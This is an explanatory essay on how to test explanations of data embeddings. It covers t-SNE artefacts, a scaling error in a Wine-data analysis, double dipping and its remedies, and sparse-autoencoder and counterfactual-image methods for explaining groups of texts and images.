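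By contrast, t-SNE tends to absorb distant outliers into existing clusters. In a sample of 5,050 users of a financial service, it mixed the 50 fraudulent users with the rest, while PCA kept most of the fraudulent users apart. Absorbed outliers can distort explanations that rely on averages. If a group of 100 cells includes one absorbed cell with a value of 100 for some gene, and the other 99 have a value of 0, the group's average is 1. DBM then includes a difference of 1 that describes none of the cells.

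### Groups torn from continuous data

Bergam and colleagues compare whole data sets, whereas Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, ask where t-SNE would put a single extra point. They hold the existing points fixed and find the best position for the new one, which gives an approximate position on the map for any point in the input space. In their tests, adding a point moved the others by only a few per cent, so the approximation seems sound.

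They applied it to 500 points from two overlapping normal distributions, moving the extra point along the line between the two centres. At 47% of the way it belonged on one side of the map, and at 48% it jumped to the other. Near the midpoint, the loss has two separate minima, and a small change in the point's position determines which is lower. Points that lie between the groups therefore end up inside one or the other, and the map doesn't show the overlap.

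The same jump can split data that have no groups. On 1,000 points from a rolled-up sheet (the "Swiss roll"), t-SNE tore the continuous surface into two pieces. A counterfactual explanation of the two pieces would give a real difference in position along the sheet, just as feature 1 differs between the halves of the cloud.

Liu and colleagues propose a perturbation score to find such places. They move each input a moderate distance forwards and backwards along the three main directions of the data, and record the largest resulting movement on the map. On the Swiss roll, the high scores lay exactly along the tear. In a harder test, they embedded photographs from ten categories together with images of textures, some of which t-SNE absorbed into clusters such as deer and trucks. The score distinguished these texture images from the clusters' genuine members with an average AUROC of 0.75. It would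 therefore rank a texture image below a genuine member about a quarter of the time, which is good enough for a warning but not for deciding which points to delete.

They describe a second kind of distortion, in which a low perplexity breaks the map into many small, arbitrary fragments. Their singularity score measures how sensitive each position is to a tiny change in the input, and they recommend raising the perplexity at least until the highest scores stop falling quickly. For 421 mouse stem cells, this gave a perplexity of 25. A competing method gave 3, which produced spurious fragments and preserved neighbourhoods less well (0.50 against 0.56, where 1 is perfect).

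### Which of these results apply to TGT's models?

TGT needs a function it can evaluate at any point, so it can't explain an ordinary t-SNE map. Liu and colleagues note that these discontinuities don't occur in PCA and other methods that learn an explicit continuous function. Bergam and colleagues' theorems also concern t-SNE itself, in which each point can move freely, rather than a network that computes positions from features.

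Linear maps are the safest. Any linear map of a normal cloud is another normal cloud, so PCA can't open a gap in one, apart from chance gaps in small samples. A neural network can. Take the cloud from the beginning of the section and the smooth function

r(x) = tanh(10x₁)

which rises steeply from −1 to 1 around zero and is almost flat elsewhere. It places 84% of the points within 0.04 of either −1 or 1. The map shows two tight groups with a few stragglers, although the function is continuous and the data have a single peak.

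scvis, the model that Plumb and colleagues used, has an incentive to do something similar, because its training includes the t-SNE objective. The affinities of a data set and its impostor are identical, so that part of the training can't distinguish strong clusters from weak ones. The network also has to reconstruct the data, which should limit the exaggeration, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. Building an impostor for a data set, training scvis on both versions and comparing the maps would be a direct test.

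The perturbation score is easy to adapt to such models and takes less compute, because one only has to evaluate r(x + change) and compare it with r(x). With the tanh model and a change of 0.2, a point at −0.1 moves by 1.52, while one at −0.8 barely moves. If most of the distance between two groups on a map comes from a narrow strip of the input, like the one near 0 here, the model has probably produced the gap.

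### The dispute over maps of cells

Biologists have debated the same problem for some years. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) argue that reducing hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two inevitably distorts the data, and that the resulting maps are counter-productive for exploratory analysis. Their argument has support from geometry, since a plane can hold at most three equidistant points. If seven cell types were all equally different, even the best arrangement (a hexagon with one type in the centre) would put some pairs twice as far apart as others.

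In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* (2024), Lause, Berens and Kobak reply that this verdict rests on inadequate measures of quality. The title refers to the original paper's claim that such maps are as arbitrary as forcing the data into the shape of an elephant. They concede that t-SNE and UMAP, a similar method, don't preserve distances. But they measured whether cells keep their neighbours and whether cells of the same class stay together, and found that the maps can still provide biologically relevant information.

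The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since neither defends distances on the map. The reply supports using the groups, because a map that keeps neighbours and classes together gives the analyst reasonable sets of cells to compare. The criticism applies to the size of δ. TGT chooses δ to close a gap on the map, so it may need a large change for one pair of cell types and a small one for another pair that differs just as much. Ranking cell types by the size of the translations between them can therefore be misleading.

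Class preservation is also only as reliable as the class labels, which may come from clustering the same measurements, as the blood cell labels did.

### One latent variable in wine, or one unscaled feature?

Even a linear map can be misleading because of the units of its inputs. The first principal component of the Wine data accounts for 99.81% of the variance, from which Reijnaers and colleagues concluded that the chemical composition of wine depends on a single latent variable.

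The cause is almost certainly one unscaled feature, the amino acid proline, which is one of 13 features in the data set. In the public file, its values run from 278 to 1,680, with a standard deviation of about 315. Magnesium has the next largest standard deviation, about 14, and no other feature's exceeds 4. Proline therefore accounts for 99.8% of the total variance. In PCA on the unscaled file, the first two components explain 99.81% and 0.17% of the variance, which matches the published total of 99.98%. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation before running PCA changes these shares to about 36% and 19%. Reijnaers and colleagues describe rescaling the finished maps, but not the input features.

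Changing proline's units from milligrams to grams would divide its values by 1,000 and make the supposed latent variable disappear. Magnesium would then hold about 91% of the variance, and the same reasoning would identify it as the key variable instead. The groups on the unscaled map are essentially bands of high, medium and low proline, much like the halves of the normal cloud.

The units probably also explain why TGT did so badly on Wine, where even linear maps scored barely above the minimum. On the rescaled PCA map, proline's whole range covers about 15 units, so raising proline by 1 moves a wine by only about 0.01. Under TGT's loss, the best translation leaves a feature unchanged if λ is larger than twice the gap between the groups times the feature's effect on the map. Here that threshold is at most 2 × 15 × 0.0107, or 0.32, and the smallest positive λ that Reijnaers and colleagues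 tried was 0.5. So for every positive λ they tried, the best translation was to change nothing. At λ = 0 the right translation has the lowest loss, but the slope is so shallow that, with a learning rate of 1, closing half the gap would take about 3,000 steps. Running TGT again on scaled features would show whether this explanation is right.

### Double dipping

Cutting the cloud at the median of feature 1 and then testing whether the halves differ in feature 1 is double dipping, which means using the same data to define groups and to test how they differ. With 1,000 points, an ordinary t-test puts the difference about 42 standard errors from zero. The test assumes that the groups were chosen without looking at feature 1, but here they were defined by it, which guarantees a difference.

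Holding out half of the points doesn't solve this problem. To group the held-out points, the analyst has to apply the cut to those points' values of feature 1, so the two groups again differ by 1.6. Gao, Bien and Witten make this point in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (2022). For the same reason, scoring a translation on held-out members of each group can't show that the groups are arbitrary.

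Plumb and colleagues drew their groups by eye on the same data they then explained. They don't attach p-values to the translations, so they make no formal error, but a reader would be wrong to take the listed genes as evidence that two cell types exist.

Gao, Bien and Witten use **selective inference**, which corrects the test instead of the data. Their method moves the two groups closer together and further apart, reruns the clustering at each distance, and records the distances that still produce the same two groups. It then compares the observed difference only with differences in that range. If the assumptions hold, a test at the 5% level wrongly finds a difference in 5% of the cases in which the groups' true averages are equal.

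The idea is easy to try on feature 1 of the cloud. The closest members of the two halves are about 0.0025 apart, so the halves can slide together by only that much before their members cross and the cut returns different groups. The relevant comparison is therefore not between 1.596 and zero but between 1.596 and values above 1.5935. If the true standard deviation is 1, the p-value is

P(difference ≥ 1.596) / P(difference ≥ 1.5935) ≈ 0.37

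so the evidence for a real difference has gone.

This result depends on knowing the true standard deviation. Estimating it within the two halves gives 0.6, because the cut has removed part of the variation, and the nominal 5% test would then find a difference in the cloud about 34% of the time. The method also assumes normal noise, which single-cell counts don't have, and the exact calculation works only for particular clustering algorithms. The method can't handle groups that an analyst drew by eye, because nobody can say which outlines the analyst would have drawn on slightly different data.

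One could adapt the method to a translation by moving the groups together along δ, passing the points through r, clustering the map again and recording when the groups change. The test would also have to account for how TGT chooses features, since the features with the largest changes are the most likely to look different by chance.

**Count splitting** (Neufeld and colleagues, 2022) divides each measurement between two tables, instead of dividing the set of cells. If a cell has eight copies of a gene's transcript, a coin toss assigns each copy to one of the tables, giving perhaps five and three. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the two tables are independent given each cell's true activity. The analyst finds the groups in one table and tests for differences in the other. If the cells differ only by counting noise, a test at the 5% level then finds a false difference 5% of the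 time.

Real counts usually vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. With a fair coin, the covariance between the two tables is

(variance − mean) / 4

For a gene with a mean of 10 and a variance of 30, the covariance between the two tables is 5 and the correlation is 0.5. Cells with high counts in one table therefore tend to have high counts in the other. Dividing the cells at the median count in the first table produces two groups whose mean counts in the second table differ by about 2.5, where the overall mean is 5.

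Later versions handle the extra variance, but only if its size is known. In *Running in circles* (2024), Hivert and colleagues object that estimating it properly requires knowing the groups already. If the estimate uses all the cells, real differences between groups are included as noise. If it is made within groups found by a clustering algorithm, it is too small, for the same reason that the halves of the cloud had a standard deviation of 0.6.

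Count splitting can show that a difference between groups is more than counting noise, but not that the cells fall into two types. If the cells in a cloud vary continuously in the activity of some gene, the upper and lower halves differ in that activity, and count splitting will correctly confirm the difference.

Count splitting suits TGT in that TGT's models can embed new data. One could use the first table to train r, define the groups and learn δ, then compute correctness and coverage on the second. The data must be split before taking logarithms or computing principal components, since the method only works on raw counts. Splitting also halves the counts, so genes with low activity become mostly zeros and may drop out of the explanation.

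**Synthetic data with one group.** ClusterDE (Song and colleagues, 2023) estimates what the whole analysis would produce if there were only one type of cell. It fits a model to the cells of both groups together, keeping each gene's distribution and the correlations between genes, and simulates new cells from that model. It then clusters the simulated cells into two groups and tests every gene as it did in the real data. Each gene's score is the strength of the difference between groups in the real data minus its strength in the simulated data.

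For the cloud in the first example, the simulation produces another cloud, cutting it also gives a difference of 1.6, and the score is about zero. Of the three remedies, only this one addresses whether there are two groups or one.

The method picks a threshold t to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported genes that are wrong. It estimates this rate as

(1 + number of scores at or below −t) / number of scores at or above t

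because genes with no real difference should be as likely to score below −t as above t. With 40 genes above the threshold and one below −t, the estimate is 2/40, or 5%. The 1 in the numerator has an awkward consequence for sparse explanations. At least 20 genes must pass for the estimate to get down to 5%, so a four-gene explanation can never pass on its own.

The result also depends on how accurately the simulation represents a single group. If one real cell type has a curved or lopsided distribution that the model doesn't reproduce, the mismatch between the real and simulated data will look like evidence for two types.

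For a translation, comparing whole explanations would be simpler. One could simulate 99 data sets with one group, run the same embedding, grouping and TGT settings on each, and rank the real result's score among theirs. If it is more extreme than all 99, the p-value is 1/100. Correctness and the size of δ would be poor scores, since they can be nearly the same for one cloud and two groups. The share of points near the boundary, 16% against 11% in the earlier table, would easily separate the two cases with 1,000 points.

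### What agreement between embeddings shows

An easier and more common check is to retrain the embedding, or use a different method, and see whether the same groups appear. Plumb and colleagues found that their model was stable when they retrained it, including after they planted signals.

Retraining can reveal some arbitrary groups. If an algorithm such as k-means has to split the ten-dimensional cloud in two, the direction of the cut depends on chance. Two fresh samples would give cuts in nearly unrelated directions. On average, these cuts would agree on only about 58% of new points, and the minimum possible is 50%.

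Stability isn't evidence that the groups are real. If feature 1 had twice the standard deviation of the other nine features, k-means would split even a single cloud of data along feature 1 every time. The same groups and the same one-feature explanation would reappear in every run and in every new sample from the same source.

Agreement between methods has the same weakness when they share an input or an assumption. The maps that Reijnaers and colleagues made of the Wine data with PCA, sparse PCA, truncated SVD and Isomap are all long and very thin. All four methods used the same unscaled proline values, so their agreement is weak evidence for the single latent variable. Bergam and colleagues found that UMAP, like t-SNE, produced much the same map for the blood cells and for their impostor. An analyst who used UMAP to check a t-SNE map would have found agreement on clusters that both methods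 exaggerate.

Comparing scores between embeddings is unreliable too. Researchers often score each clustering by how well its clusters separate in its own embedding. One model might push clusters far apart but misplace some points at the edges, while another assigns every point correctly but leaves less space between clusters. The first can get the higher silhouette score. Wang and Ye (2024) prove in *Deep Clustering Evaluation* that such comparisons can fail to pick the better clustering, however much data there is, even if the measure ranks clusterings perfectly within each embedding.

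Their solution is to score every clustering on several maps, look for maps that rank the clusterings similarly, and combine the scores from those maps. One could compare translations the same way, by extending the earlier check that applies one translation to several trained models. But the procedure still treats agreement as a sign of quality, and maps that share a bias will also agree.

More informative tests change something that the maps have in common. One can scale the features differently, add a linear method to a set of neighbour-based ones, or use cells from other animals and another laboratory. One can also group the cells using half of the genes, then look for a dip in density between the groups in the other half. In the normal cloud, the other features would show no difference between the groups. A gradual change that affects many genes at once would produce a difference but not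 necessarily a dip, so a difference alone is not enough to show that the groups are separate.

The bipolar cell types have stronger support than any of these checks could give, because the shapes of the stained cells don't depend on any embedding or choice of units.

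## How can explanations of text and image embeddings be tested?

The explanations so far have used features that a person can name, such as genes, tax rates or types of chest pain. Text and image models instead receive tokens (words or pieces of words) or pixels, and a short list of those explains little. Brightening the background of a photograph changes most of its pixels, but a viewer sees one change. Inserting "not" into a review changes one token and can reverse the meaning, while translating the review into French changes nearly every token and should preserve the meaning. The number of changed pixels or tokens is therefore a poor measure of how many things about the input are different.

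An explanation of a text or image embedding has to use features such as "asks the reader a question" or "has blond hair". Another model usually supplies these features, and it makes errors, so the features need testing as well as the explanation.

### Comparing groups with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an embedding as a long list of features, almost all of them zero for any one input, and then reconstructs the embedding from the nonzero ones. The features often match ideas people recognise. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses these features to describe how sets of texts differ.

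Jiang and colleagues pass each text through the language model Llama 3.3 70B and read its internal state at one layer with an autoencoder that has 65,536 features. A feature counts as present in a text if it is active on at least one token. A language model labels each feature after seeing passages where the feature is active and passages where it isn't. To compare two groups, they subtract the share of texts that contain a feature in one group from the share in the other, and list the features with the largest differences.

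This is DBM with only the largest entries kept, and with yes-or-no features in place of genes. Each text has few active features, but the difference between two groups need not be sparse, so the length of the explanation depends on how many features are kept. Jiang and colleagues keep the top five in some experiments. In others they keep up to 200 and have a language model condense them into at most ten hypotheses.

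One test of the method used two data sets with known answers. One contains movie descriptions labelled by genre. The other contains 500 chatbot responses that GPT-4o rewrote in 13 tones. GPT-5 then compared the top five feature labels with the true genre or tone and scored the match 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for an unrelated one. As a baseline, GPT-5 read both sets of texts and described the main difference in a sentence.

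| Method | Movie genres | Tones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse autoencoder, top five features | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 reading both sets | 0.90 | 0.78 |

The autoencoder recovers most of the known differences, but the baseline is clearly better on movies and about as good on tones. The comparison may favour the autoencoder, because GPT-5 is instructed to grade the closest match when a description lists several items, and the autoencoder's five labels have more chances to match than the baseline's one sentence. The scores would also be easier to interpret if we knew how the labels for one genre score against the name of another. If the labels for romances scored 0.4 against "action", for example, an average of 0.75 would be less impressive.

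### Chance differences between the groups

Jiang and colleagues also compared how different language models responded to the same prompts, a test with no known right answer. A language model judged whether each hypothesis held for each response. Grok-4, for example, offered further help 46 percentage points more often than any of the nine other models. This check can catch a wrong feature label because the judge uses the text instead of the feature.

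However, they count a hypothesis as valid if the difference exceeds one percentage point, which is a low bar. Suppose two models behave identically, and for 10% of prompts the judge finds the property in only one of the two responses, equally often for each model. With 1,000 prompts, the difference would exceed one point in the predicted direction about 15% of the time. Two of the four valid hypotheses about LLaVA-Next, which they compared with the single model Vicuna-7B, have differences of only 1.3 and 1.4 points. The others, at 5.1 and 15.9, are much safer. (Chance is less of a problem in the comparison with nine models, because the target has to beat the highest of the nine.)

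The judge also checks the hypotheses on the same responses that suggested them, which is double dipping. Choosing features on half of the prompts and checking the hypotheses on the other half would fix this. Another good control is to split one model's responses randomly into two groups and run the whole procedure on them, since any hypothesis judged valid would then be a false positive.

Such controls are important because there are so many features. If someone tested each of the 61,521 labelled features at the 5% level, about 3,000 would appear to differ between two random groups. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) recommends that researchers who generate many hypotheses also use statistical methods for testing many at once.

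Even a large difference can be an artefact. One valid hypothesis is that GPT-OSS-120B's responses contain corrupted characters 35 points more often than those of any other model. This is true of these texts, but the cause may be how they were saved.

### Telling groups apart is not the same as moving a point

A reader can use a verified hypothesis to judge which group a text probably belongs to, but it doesn't show that adding the property to a text would make an embedding model place it in that group. For example, "mentions a room" separates hotel reviews from restaurant reviews well. Adding "there was plenty of room between the tables" to a restaurant review gives it the property, but the model would probably still place it among the restaurant reviews.

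Correctness and coverage have no direct counterpart in these comparisons, because the comparisons don't move any text. Jiang and colleagues report a measure called coverage, but it is the share of prompts for which at least one hypothesis holds only for the target model's response.

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, state the goal of telling groups apart explicitly. Their method, HypotheSAEs, trains an autoencoder on text embeddings, selects the features that best predict an outcome, and has a language model describe each one. It selects them with a regression that penalises the sum of absolute weights, much as TGT penalises the sum of absolute changes. If the outcome is 1 for group B and 0 for group A, the separation score of a property is

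S = | P(group B, given the property) − P(group B, without it) |

In tests on news headlines, speeches in Congress and restaurant reviews, 45 of the method's 60 hypotheses were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for the other methods. This is good evidence that the properties predict the outcomes, but not evidence about what would happen if someone edited the texts. Peng, Movva and colleagues make a similar distinction in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, arguing that sparse autoencoders are especially good for discovering unknown concepts, even if they are less effective for acting on known ones.

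One can partly test movement without writing new text. The decoder in HypotheSAEs is linear, so changing a few features by a vector v moves the reconstructed embedding by Wv, where W is the decoder's weight matrix. One could change the k features with the largest average differences between the groups, add the resulting shift to every embedding in group A, and compute correctness and coverage. Two features can reproduce almost any gap on a two-dimensional map, but not in these embeddings, which have 1,536 dimensions.

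The full test is to have a language model rewrite the texts of group A so that they have the property, then embed the new versions. It needs a control in which the same model rewrites the texts without adding the property, because rewriting alone may move their embeddings.

Jiang and colleagues used this kind of intervention in a case study of a language model's responses, not positions in an embedding. In 10,000 examples from the training data of the model Tulu-3, their method linked mathematical prompts to responses containing "I hope it is correct". They then wrote new prompts that varied five features and gave them to the trained model. Tulu-3 used the phrase when a problem had several parts and involved a character, sometimes even for coding problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct never used it. The paper that introduced Tulu-3 confirms that the phrase came from a formatting instruction to the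 model that generated the training examples.

### Errors in the names and the dictionary

A reader sees the name of a feature, not the feature itself. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much predictive power a name can lose. The separation scores of the feature and of the named property differ by at most

(1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(P(no property), P(feature inactive))

Here precision is how often the feature is active when the text has the property, and recall is how often the text has the property when the feature is active. Suppose a feature is active in 5% of texts and has a separation score of 0.40, and its name has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.8. The limit on the loss is then 0.2 / 0.95 = 0.21, so the named property has a score of at least 0.19. If recall were 0.5, the limit would be 0.53, which is more than the feature's whole score, so there would be no guarantee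 that the named property separates the groups. The actual loss may be much smaller than the limit, so measuring the named property's score on new texts is still worthwhile.

The set of features, or dictionary, can also be incomplete. Jiang and colleagues used a dictionary of 65,536 features, of which 4,015 have no label. They think this may be because the supplier removed many features related to harmful content. If two groups of texts differ mainly in such content, an explanation based on this dictionary could contain only a secondary difference, with no indication that the main one is missing.

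Jiang and colleagues also mention feature absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive on some texts it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead. For example, a feature for animals might stay inactive on texts about dogs because there is a separate feature for dogs. A group with many texts about dogs could then seem to mention animals less often than another group.

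Accurate names can still reflect a third factor. If the reviews in one group are longer, many features will be more common there just because each text has more tokens that could activate them. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) shows that HypotheSAEs can account for such known factors when it selects features.

The choice of features affects which groups appear. Jiang and colleagues clustered 1,000 solutions to mathematical word problems using only 500 features related to step-by-step reasoning, and found three groups with different styles of explanation. Given only descriptions of the three groups, a language model assigned between 55% and 75% of each group's texts to the correct group, compared with about 33% by guessing. The groups are therefore recognisable, but they are barely separated in an ordinary embedding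 of the same texts. On a measure of cluster separation, they scored only 2.4 to 4.3 standard deviations better than a random set of texts, whereas clusters made from the ordinary embedding, which followed the content of the problems, scored 16 to 46 standard deviations better.

### Shifts inside a text embedding

Another approach to text changes the embedding directly. The analyst adds δ, the difference between the two groups' average embeddings, to the embedding z of a text. A decoder g then converts z + δ back into text.

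This differs from the translations of Plumb and colleagues because δ is added after the embedding model r has done its work. The average of the starting group therefore lands exactly on the average of the target group, whatever the model has learned. Correctness and coverage at z + δ reflect only the shapes of the groups. The positions worth testing are those of the decoded texts after the model has embedded them again:

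r(g(z + δ))

These can be far from z + δ if the decoder is poor, or if no real text has that embedding.

A decoder may also change a text when δ is zero, so the scores should be compared with that baseline. Suppose 80 of 100 hotel reviews land among the restaurant reviews after being shifted and decoded. If 5 land there with δ = 0, the shift causes most of the movement, but if 60 do, the decoder causes most of it. For the same reason, readers should compare g(z + δ) with g(z), not with the original text, to see what the shift changed.

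The equivalent of sparsity is the number of properties that differ between those two decoded texts, as counted by a person or another model. A single direction in the embedding can involve many properties. If the groups are biographies of women and men, and more of the women than the men are nurses, δ will probably include profession as well as gender. The decoded text might then change a nurse into a surgeon along with the pronouns. That would reasonably describe how these two groups differ, but it would be misleading about gender alone.

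To plant a known difference, one could rewrite a random half of the texts in the past tense, compute δ between the halves and apply it to new texts. Only the tense of the new texts should change. As a control, one could leave both halves as they are, in which case δ should be close to zero and have almost no effect on the decoded texts.

### What gets lost between the embedding and the image

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* applies the same kind of shift to images, and suggests that it would work for text with a suitable decoder. The method, DiDAE, expresses an image's embedding in terms of a dictionary of directions. It then moves the embedding along one direction, to the highest or lowest value in a set of validation images. A generator produces the edited image from the new embedding. This changes a single feature by a separate distance for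 each image, similar to the scaled directions of *GLOBE-CE*. The paper mostly uses the method to explain classifiers.

In one experiment, researchers tested how many edits to an embedding still worked after being turned into images. They trained a classifier to distinguish fireboats from lifeboats, using photographs filtered so that a jet of water was a misleading clue. They first counted the edits that changed the decision of a linear copy of the classifier inside the embedding. Next, they generated the images and counted those that changed the real classifier's decision. They then re-embedded the images and kept only those in which the chosen feature had moved in the intended direction.

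For the water jet, these three counts were 444, 109 and 92. A feature automatically named "hertfordshire" began with 309 successful edits and ended with 4. Checking only the shifted embeddings would have ranked it as the second most important feature, which would have been seriously misleading.

Even the final check is fairly weak, since it passes any movement in the right direction and doesn't measure the other features. Some edits to another feature, named "tracks", rearranged the whole scene instead of adding rails. A stricter test would embed each generated image again and measure how much the other features changed.

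A single direction may also capture only part of a concept. Removing a misleading direction from the embedding of face photographs and retraining a classifier eliminated 23% of the classifier's error, while retraining on DiDAE's edited images eliminated 71%. The researchers attribute the difference to the same concept being spread over several directions.

### Fidelity, understandability and sufficiency

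*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* proposes three criteria for scoring counterfactual images and a method, SCE, to meet them. The criteria apply to counterfactuals for image classifiers, but most of the measures could be adapted to groups in an embedding.

The first measure of fidelity is the flip rate, the share of edited images that change the classifier's decision. Adversarial patterns can also change the decision, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate the classifier and counted how many of the flips also occurred in the second network. They tested this on face photographs in which they had planted a copyright tag in the corner that correlated with smiling. They then retrained the classifier using feedback from a simulated user who examined the edited images. The gain is the share of the original error that retraining removed.

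| Method | Flip rate | Share of flips that also work on the second network | Share of all edits that work on both | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SCE | 94% | 100% | 94% | 70% |
| ACE (images) | 34% | 56% | 19% | 38% |
| DiME | 89% | 12% | 11% | 3% |
| FastDiME | 58% | 15% | 9% | 8% |

The fourth column is the product of the two before it. This ACE is unrelated to the method of the same name for clusters of cells. DiME has a high flip rate, but its images are almost useless for correcting the classifier. The fourth column predicts the gain much better than the flip rate does. The 2026 paper uses this combined measure, which also avoids rewarding methods that rarely succeed. For example, on a data set of simple squares, ACE changed only 3.4% of decisions, but all of those flips also worked on the second network.

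Both networks could still share a weakness, since some adversarial patterns fool many models trained on the same data. The gain from retraining is more robust evidence, because retraining on meaningless patterns shouldn't help. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found this kind of retraining the most consistently effective of the correction methods they compared, though Bender also worked on both image papers.

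For groups in an embedding, one would re-embed the edited images and compute correctness and coverage instead of the flip rate. None of the published measures corresponds to coverage. Sufficiency is closest in aim because it favors varied explanations, but its measure only compares the directions of two edits to the same image.

Understandability depends on how many meaningful properties change. A separate encoder, used only for evaluation, translates both images into these properties, and the score measures how concentrated the change is in a few of them. The 2025 paper takes the property that changes most, divides the average change in the others by that largest change, and subtracts the result from 1. The 2026 paper uses the Hoyer measure. If hair colour changes by 3 and apparent sex by 1, the first score is 0.67 and the second is 0.36, so the two papers' scores aren't comparable.

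On photographs where hair colour was the label and sex was the misleading clue, DiDAE had a Hoyer score of 0.61 and SCE had 0.30. But only 59% of DiDAE's edits worked on both networks, compared with 97% of SCE's. The classifier relied on both properties, so changing only one often did not change the decision. This resembles the trade-off between the number of features and correctness in TGT. DiDAE still had the higher gain, 36% against 23%, although the result for SCE comes from a single run.

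The encoder used for this score recognises only hair colour and sex, so an edit that also made the person look 20 years older could still receive a perfect score of 1. The researchers trained the encoder on the same labels as DiDAE's dictionary, and the paper acknowledges that this favours DiDAE.

### Planting differences outside the dictionary

The water jet experiment has a similar problem. The researchers used the dictionary's own water jet feature to select the training photographs, so the planted clue was certain to have a matching feature. DiDAE's success shows that its ranking works when the dictionary contains a matching feature, but an analyst with new data doesn't know whether the dictionary has one.

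The classifier for freight and passenger cars is a more realistic case, since it was trained on unaltered photographs. DiDAE identified rail tracks and graffiti as misleading clues, and earlier research had already identified graffiti. The correction for tracks is much less certain. Average accuracy over the four groups (freight and passenger cars, each with and without tracks) rose from 96.4% to 97.2%. But the original classifier misclassified only one of 28 freight cars with tracks, and correcting that error would raise the average by 0.9 points, more than the whole improvement.

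A harder test would introduce a difference chosen without reference to the dictionary. The copyright tag is a good example because its position in the image is known exactly. One could add it to a random half of the photographs, check that the embedding separates the halves, and see whether the method identifies the tag. Then one could remove from the dictionary the features that respond to tags and run the method again. A reliable method would now report that it can't explain the difference, instead of presenting some other feature as the explanation.
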